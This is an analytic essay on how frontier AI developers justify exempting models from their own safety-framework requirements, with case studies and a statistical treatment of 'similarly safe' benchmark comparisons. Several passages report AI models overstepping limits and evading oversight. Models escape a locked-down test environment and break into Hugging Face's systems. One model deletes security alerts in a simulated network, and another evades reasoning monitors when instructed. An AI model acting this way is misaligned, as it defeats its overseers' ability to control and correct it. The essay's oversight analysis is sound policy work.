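# How frontier AI developers should justify exempting a model from safety requirements

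## What AI developers require of a model, and the ways a model is let off

In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and the safeguards a model must have at each level of capability. Frameworks apply to frontier models, the most capable at the time, and cover a few extreme harms, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research or act outside human control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

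Developers sometimes release a model that does not meet one of their own requirements. An exemption, broadly, is any decision that lets a model go ahead without meeting a requirement that would otherwise apply. Engineers in spaceflight, defense and nuclear power have granted exemptions for decades, under written procedures that auditors later examined. AI developers need to work out which features of an exemption preserve the safety margin and which only produce paperwork.

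### From threshold to release

The central rule of a framework is that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer must put certain protections in place before releasing it or, in the worst cases, developing it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure. This structure is appealing because a developer can commit to a response to a danger that does not exist yet, without putting the safeguards in place too early.

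The level of ability is called a capability threshold, and two kinds of rule depend on it. An evaluation requirement means the developer must run a given test before or after release. A mitigation requirement means it must give the model a given safeguard, such as misuse filters, monitoring, or protection against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Skipping a test can do more damage than it seems to, because without a result nobody learns that the model has crossed the threshold, and the mitigation requirement is never applied.

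OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguard requirements to a model's capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant security flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards that meet this standard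 during development.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, which it runs on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker would look for ways around refusals. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Slower work by human experts can follow. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

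In 2026 a model went through this chain at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI published its finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had entered the training data, so it built a new version from 20 severe and more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that version too, and discovered and used two previously unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

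OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In the company's tests of whether the model could be talked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also added monitors that stop suspicious actions and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It judged the protections sufficient and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on September 3.

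### Six routes around a requirement

OpenAI followed the main process with Astra by testing it, finding that it exceeded the threshold and adding safeguards. Developers can also exempt a model at several points in this process. The examples in the table are invented.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability decision | The developer finds that the requirement was never triggered for this model. | "It only transcribes speech, so the biology tests do not cover it." |
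| Similarity claim | The developer relies on the results of a model it has already assessed. | "Version 4.1 is version 4 with a new voice, so the old results stand." |
| Tailoring | The developer adjusts the requirements to a project, normally at the start, and records the reasons and the approval. | "Only our own staff will use this model, so we will replace customer identity checks with fuller logging." |
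| Deviation or waiver | A team seeks relief from a requirement that does bind its model; NASA, the US space agency, speaks of a deviation before the requirement comes under formal control for the project and of a waiver afterward. | "The outside testers cannot start until March, and we ask to release in February." |
| Risk acceptance | A named official signs a decision to live with a known hazard. | "The filter misses one attack in fifty, and the chief executive signs for that." |
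| Rewriting the rule | The developer changes the framework so that the requirement no longer exists, or no longer bites. | "From Monday we require outside testing only where feasible." |

Several of these routes already appear in the published frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous model falls under the company's framework. If a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distills (trains a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Leadership accepts any remaining risk and can decide without the advisory group. But OpenAI's framework has no waiver procedure, so a team that cannot meet a requirement has good reason to try another of these routes.

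Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows similar exceptions. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It reassesses a later version of a model only if the version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. For a model over a critical threshold, Google recommends a level of security for the weights but may "otherwise assess" that the security in place is adequate, so the recommended level is closer to a default than a requirement.

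The choice of route matters even when the facts are the same. Suppose a small model was never given a hacking test. If the developer makes an applicability decision, no test is recorded as missing and nobody signs for a risk. If the developer grants a waiver, someone has to write down which test was skipped and why that is tolerable. If the developer rewrites the rule, every later model is excused from the test as well.

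If a requirement is worded loosely enough, a developer will seldom need any of the six routes. OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did pause some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On August 28, with new security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. According to the announcement, Astra's safeguards must stop malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.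 This can be read either as the missing Critical standard or as OpenAI accepting a risk and judging its own safeguards good enough.

Rewriting the requirements is the option that developers have most consistently kept for letting a model off. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, while nine set conditions for halting a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. A new version can also be stricter than the old one.

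### When relief is right, and why it is dangerous

Some exemptions are clearly correct. A test can be wrong for a particular model. If OpenAI's rules had required it to base the Astra decision on the public ExploitBench score, it would have been right to seek an exemption, because a score is weak evidence when the model may have seen the questions. A requirement can also be flawed in itself. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI stopped checking safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, and called that approach flawed. A developer still bound by such a rule does better to record an exemption and run a better check than to comply.

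A safeguard can also be redundant. Google requires protections against misuse only for models it releases to outsiders, on the sensible view that filters meant to stop hostile customers do little for a model that outsiders can't use.

Delay is the contested reason for exempting a model, though safety requirements clearly do impose burdens. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also reported that many research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety research first, which implies that the stricter rules had delayed some of that research too. The requirements can also hinder defenders, because checks that stop an attacker sometimes stop a person trying to fix the same flaw.

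Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Developers also use a similar argument about marginal risk, reasoning that a model adds little danger if other developers' models already pose the same danger. Google includes the abilities and protections of other public models among its considerations. This reasoning can be sound in a single case, but every developer can apply it to every other. The Frontier Model Forum, whose own members rely on the argument, warns that it may lead to gradual "risk creep".

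The first danger of exemptions is that the developer requesting one benefits if it is granted. A developer that exempts its own model can release it sooner, and the people who review the request usually work for the people who want the release. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive for risk. The study graded documents, and a company's practices may be better or worse than its documents suggest. But outsiders have to rely mostly on those documents, and the study found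 them full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a developer decides whether to pause.

The other danger is that nobody notices when a model loses some of its safety margin, the protection it has beyond what an ordinary day demands. A model with a safeguard removed answers questions exactly as it did before, and since most users are not planning an attack, months can pass without any sign of the change. The Astra release contains a real loss of this kind, though an exemption did not cause it. OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures but was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misconduct. When testers instructed Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Customers would not have noticed this weakness. It came to light because OpenAI ran the test and published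 the result, and exempting a model from a test removes that chance of discovery.

Some frameworks now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and that developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. OpenAI covers both regimes in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practice, which in places goes beyond the law.

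### What makes an exemption defensible

An exemption is defensible if an informed outsider could check it, if somebody could have refused it, and if it ends.

The outsider can be an auditor or a regulator who reads the file in confidence, as long as the file names the requirement, the model and the evidence. Such a reader can check a test score that comes with a date and a method, but not a statement like "We judged the risk acceptable." OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that a risk is tolerable, though OpenAI describes that as a goal. The same approach would suit a request for an exemption.

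The reviewer must be able to refuse an exemption. If the person who approves it is also responsible for meeting the release date, or if leadership can bypass the reviewer, the review may improve the document without changing the decision. An exemption also needs an end, which can be a date or an event, such as the missing test becoming available or the next version of the model being released. Without one, the exemption becomes permanent for that model and probably extends to its successors.

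Under OpenAI's existing clause on marginal risk, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it discloses the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to show this. These conditions give outsiders a lot to check. The provision for refusing an exemption is weaker, because the decision stays with OpenAI's leadership unless the board steps in. The clause also only partly provides for the exemption to end. If the other developer tightens its safeguards, OpenAI may have to tighten its own to stay more protective, but if the other developer does nothing, the lower level can stand indefinitely.

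## Deciding that a requirement does not apply

Most requirements in a safety framework are conditional, so a developer can avoid one by finding that its condition was not met, without anyone having to grant an exemption. Most of these decisions are routine and correct. The hard ones arise when a model is a borderline case or when the developer worded the condition vaguely. In those cases, the company that wants to release the model also decides how to interpret its own requirement.

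Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that the older version of the policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models lacked the abilities in question, because the opposite finding could have forced it to slow down alone. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. He had a reason to stress the pressure, since he was explaining why the company had dropped its binding commitments, but the incentive he describes is to be expected.

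### GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy condition

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long computing tasks. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) with it, describing the model's tests and safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model met the definition, though it had no proof that it did. It relied on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and a series of attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the preset mark on all three, and it completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regards success on all three tests as necessary for High but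 not sufficient.

Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating requires OpenAI to secure the model's weights and guard against misuse before an external release. It also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, when OpenAI uses the model at large scale internally. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages, tracked risky accounts and asked heavy users of the most dangerous functions to verify their identity.

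It did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

OpenAI explained in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards when deployed internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

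Four passages of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 bear on whether that reading is right.

| Passage | Wording | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | OpenAI must have safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". | Favors the critics. The sentence contains no condition about autonomy. |
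| Risks of High cybersecurity, in the neighboring column | Models that can bypass sandboxes or monitoring are a danger "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". | Favors OpenAI. |
| Entry for long-range autonomy, in a list of abilities still under study | A model with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" needs a misalignment safeguards report. | Unclear. It could cover every High model, or only High models that also have long-range autonomy. |
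| Appendix C.2, on safeguards against misalignment | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims that can show the risk is sufficiently small. | Favors the critics. A model without autonomy satisfies the requirement instead of escaping it. |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. The column on risks describes two dangers. One is that attackers will use the model to automate their work, which misalignment safeguards would do little to prevent. The other is that the model will slip out of OpenAI's own controls. Misalignment safeguards do address this second danger, but the framework ties it to autonomy, so on this reading a model without that autonomy doesn't need them.

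The appendix is harder to reconcile with this, because it lists lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement. There would have been little point in listing it if lack of autonomy already exempted a model. Zach Stein-Perlman's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It was published in April 2025, ten months before any release depended on how the rule was read. The post doesn't settle whether autonomy was an additional condition, but it shows how a careful outside reader summarized the rule.

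Both readings depend on whether the model has long-range autonomy, but they place the burden of proof differently. Under the appendix, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it, with long-range autonomy evaluations named as the evidence, while under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are not required until someone finds that the model has it. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and had no evidence "yet" that the model had the ability.

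OpenAI applied two different standards of evidence in the same document. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well.

The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce novel results after tens of hours of work on a hard cybersecurity task. In one simulated network, the model set off security alerts, found a stray key in a log, used it to get into the system that collected the alerts, and deleted the alerts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored it 0.88 out of 1 for the ability to sabotage AI research when told to, higher than earlier models and human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken any safety argument that rests mainly on what a model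 cannot do.

However, the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and it failed the hardest exercises in evading defenses. Apollo found that it rarely deceived anyone covertly. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it requires that the model be able to carry out a severe threat such as a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction, tricking people where necessary. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do that. But the proxies had no threshold, so outsiders could not check the finding, and no result could clearly have contradicted it.

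Objections came within days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group also alleged a legal violation, because California's law on such frameworks had taken effect in January. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

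An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing and governance process, that it "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, because it means a body outside the product team considered the question, but it doesn't address the objection about timing. OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the same document that relied on it, when the only alternatives were to delay the model's internal use or admit a breach. The framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether an ambiguous model is covered, but it assigns nobody to decide what an ambiguous safeguard requirement means. Gallagher points out that no independent body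 exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

### The question returns in July

Five months later, two newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model) escaped a locked-down test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that they had operated independently for days.

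According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and by the next day OpenAI had evidence that its agents were responsible. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

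OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, so the February argument applied again, but its main support was gone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a model able to carry out the break-in clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in illustrates a weakness of any finding that a model cannot do something. The next model may be able to do it, and nobody is obliged to check again. The break-in does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a weaker model.

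The disputed safeguards are also directly relevant to the breach. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, and it said in August that this monitoring had not covered all uses of models with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products, which were not applied to this run, would have prevented the attack. It is uncertain whether the misalignment requirement would have changed this. The requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have offered another interpretation of the trigger by arguing that a test is not a deployment.

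The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but thought the point could be disputed because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown that they could exploit the most severe ones, such as flaws that give control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. On August 7 it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but did not explain why the attack fell short of Critical. It evidently placed the unreleased model below Critical too, since it later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

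OpenAI handled Astra more cautiously, tightening its controls about three weeks before it reached a firm finding. This matched a practice described in its May 2026 framework for regulators, where OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. That statement describes past conduct and is not a commitment to do the same every time. In the framework, OpenAI also sets out levels of risk for loss of control, based partly on autonomy and deception, but calls most of them exploratory.

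The new monitoring rules avoid the February problem because nobody has to decide first whether the model is autonomous. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An engineer can look up whether a run involves tools, although "Sol capability or higher" still leaves something to judgment. OpenAI also stated in September that the danger of unauthorized action by the model applies during internal development as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework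 itself.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold that Anthropic could barely rule out

Anthropic made a similar decision in the same month as the GPT-5.3-Codex release. Its policy at the time had a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, which would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold.

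In the same notice Anthropic conceded that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which includes much of what an affirmative case would have included. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

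This was still an exemption from the formal requirement, and Anthropic wrote and judged its own report. But being wrong about the threshold would have mattered much less than it would have at OpenAI, because most of the required analysis existed anyway. Anthropic also made the promise before Opus 4.6, so it had accepted the extra work before it knew what it would have to report.

Anthropic had also been willing to report ambiguous cases as shortfalls. In October 2024 it listed the cases in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy. One was a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month interval whose definition was unclear. Another was a change to its autonomy tests that, on one reading of the policy, required updating the policy too. A company looking for a favorable reading could have left both off the list. Neither admission harmed Anthropic much, since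 it then clarified the wording and extended the interval to six months.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's rules uses a looser trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those already analyzed, and it then has 30 days to do so.

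The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. It compares a new model with models that Anthropic has analyzed, not simply with the last release, so in principle a series of small capability gains cannot add up to a large one without an analysis. Yet an analysis in an ordinary system card counts, so each new card can raise the baseline for the next model. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a released model is not significantly more capable, the next Risk Report should still cover it, so the likely result is a delay of some months. That delay could matter a great deal for a dangerous model, but it is far better than no analysis.

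One trigger in the policy is much firmer. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the company thinks of the model's capabilities. An employee could notice a breach of that rule without testing the model.

### Exemption by label

A developer can also avoid interpreting a threshold by labeling the model as something the rule doesn't cover. Two releases in the spring of 2025 are well-known examples.

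In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. The framework OpenAI published the next day applies to "every frontier model" planned for external release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term. In May OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new public web page but still did not publish a system card.

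Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and withheld its equivalent document, the model card, on that basis. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after public access began. In both cases the company used the label to justify not publishing, which is less serious than not testing, and neither model is known to have caused serious harm as a result. Still, "experimental" describes the developer's plans for a model, not what the model can do or how many people can use it.

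Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that its limit did not cover a model built for writing software. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on a computer than in one that chats. Although the rule was unusually clear, with a named test and a number, xAI still exempted the model by labeling it a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

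In the other case, Google treated an updated product as a "mode" of an existing model. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a setting in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer, raising its score on a hard reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week afterward, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the label that let Google rely on the existing evaluations was wrong.

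### How to make the decision

A developer should decide whether a requirement applies before the release, and should settle disputed wording before any model depends on it. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the text and leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI could have put the autonomy condition through this procedure in the ten months between publishing the framework and releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. When readers told Anthropic in early 2026 that its definition of faster AI progress could mean two things, Anthropic published a clarification in a new version of the policy, with an entry in the changelog. A policy update like this is easier to find and object to than a note deep in one model's system card.

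Someone outside the release team should make the finding that a requirement does not apply. OpenAI's advisory group only partly meets this standard, because it is not independent of the company's leadership. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the rules and also helps approve releases, so the same person can decide whether a requirement applies to a model and take part in approving its release. An annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures may catch a misreading, but only after the model is in use. The person who decides should also record the requirement's trigger, the evidence, and the result that would have changed the decision. The GPT-5.3-Codex finding did not say what result would have changed it.

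If it remains unclear whether a requirement applies, the developer should treat it as triggered. This will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, and could do so often if thresholds are vague. The burden depends on what the requirement demands. OpenAI accepted this burden for hacking ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic accepted most of it for Opus 4.6 by writing a report. The rule matters most when nobody can yet measure the triggering condition, as with long-range autonomy in February 2026, because a developer that waits for proof may get it only from an incident. If the safeguards cannot be ready in time, the developer can concede that the requirement applies and ask for a waiver.

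## Arguing that a model is as safe as one already assessed

Google made a similarity claim when it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations for the updated Deep Think. Such claims are often reasonable, because developers release models in families and update them frequently, and months of expert testing on a slightly smaller model in the same family would mostly repeat what they already know. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it should have little left to do for those two.

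The talk described a clause in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable general-purpose models and their "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Appendix 2 of that chapter sets the conditions for relying on an earlier model, called the safe reference model.

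### The EU rule

A model can serve as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. It also presumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
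3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
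3. There is no known difference between the models, for instance in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable ground to think the risk has grown.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk. The comparison is also between specific versions of models, so a version with web access needs its own. Because scores are imprecise and the developer may not know everything about the reference model, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but it does not specify how wide.

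If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or to complete everything it skipped. This clause does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, but other parts of the Code would require action if the developer found the newer model's risks unacceptable.

The status relieves a developer of four duties:

- having independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk;
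- giving outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk after release;
- sending the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified;
- publishing a summary of the Model Report, and of the developer's safety framework too if all its models qualify.

The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies both halves of the comparison, and it must explain why no outside evaluator took part. The regulator can therefore check the claim, but everyone else loses the outside test and the public summary, which are their most likely ways to find out if it is wrong.

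The first condition has a gap, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it to the Code's standard. The gap now matters little for frontier models, which far outscore any model from that time. It matters more for small models, and for later models that a developer compares with those small models.

### How much a one-point gap can hide

The benchmark condition seems the easiest of the six to check, since it only requires comparing two numbers. Suppose a developer uses a 400-question benchmark of hacking knowledge, and the reference model gets 62% right and the new model 63%. The developer wants to call that difference negligible.

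Both scores contain chance error, because a different set of similar questions would have given slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. That is about 2.4 points for each model here. If the two samples of questions are independent, the errors combine like this:

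- Standard error of the difference: √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.63 × 0.37/400) ≈ 3.4 points.
- One-sided 95% upper bound on the true increase: 1 + 1.645 × 3.4 ≈ 6.6 points.

A bound calculated this way falls below the true increase only about one time in twenty, so although the developer observed a gain of one point, it cannot rule out a gain of six. On a benchmark with 164 questions, the size of the coding test HumanEval, the bound would be nearly 10 points.

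Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions. To reduce it from 5.6 points to 2, the developer needs about 3,200 questions for each model. Even then, if the observed gain is one point, the upper bound on the true gain is three points.

A developer can also reduce the uncertainty without adding questions, by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers question by question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and only those on which the models disagree affect the result. Suppose that the new model is right and the old one wrong on 49 of the 400 questions, and the reverse is true on 45. The new model leads by four questions, or one point, as before, but the models disagree on only 94 questions, whereas two unrelated sets of answers with the same scores would disagree on about 188. The correlation between the models' answers is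 therefore 0.5. The upper bound falls to about 5.0 points, and the developer needs about 1,600 questions to reduce the uncertainty to 2 points. Closely related models may agree more often, which would further lower both the upper bound and the number of questions needed.

The developer can also ask each question several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. In controlled experiments, averaging out this randomness allowed differences several times smaller to be detected. However, questions that come in groups, such as several about the same piece of software, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions, so treating them as unrelated understates the standard error. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error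 on one reading test.

A developer cannot show that the models are equally capable by arguing that the difference between 62% and 63% is not statistically significant. Accepting this argument would reward bad testing, because the fewer questions a benchmark has, the larger a gain must be to be significant. A developer could then pass almost any model by using a short enough test. Insignificant gaps are also common. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

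It is better to decide before the test how large a gain would be tolerable and to accept the claim only if the upper bound is below that. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) similarly reports how large a change its test could have missed whenever it detects no change in a model. A non-inferiority test has to be long. For an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged model has gained less than 2 points, a developer needs about 7,300 questions per model, or about half that with the pairing described above.

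The Code can be read as allowing this approach. It lists sufficient sample sizes and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, and it would be unworkable without some tolerance for error. If a developer ran five separate benchmarks on a new model and an equally capable reference model, the new model would score at or below the reference on all five only about one time in 32. But the Code sets no maximum for the upper bound, so the developer must set one and explain why a gain of that size would not matter.

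### What equal scores leave out

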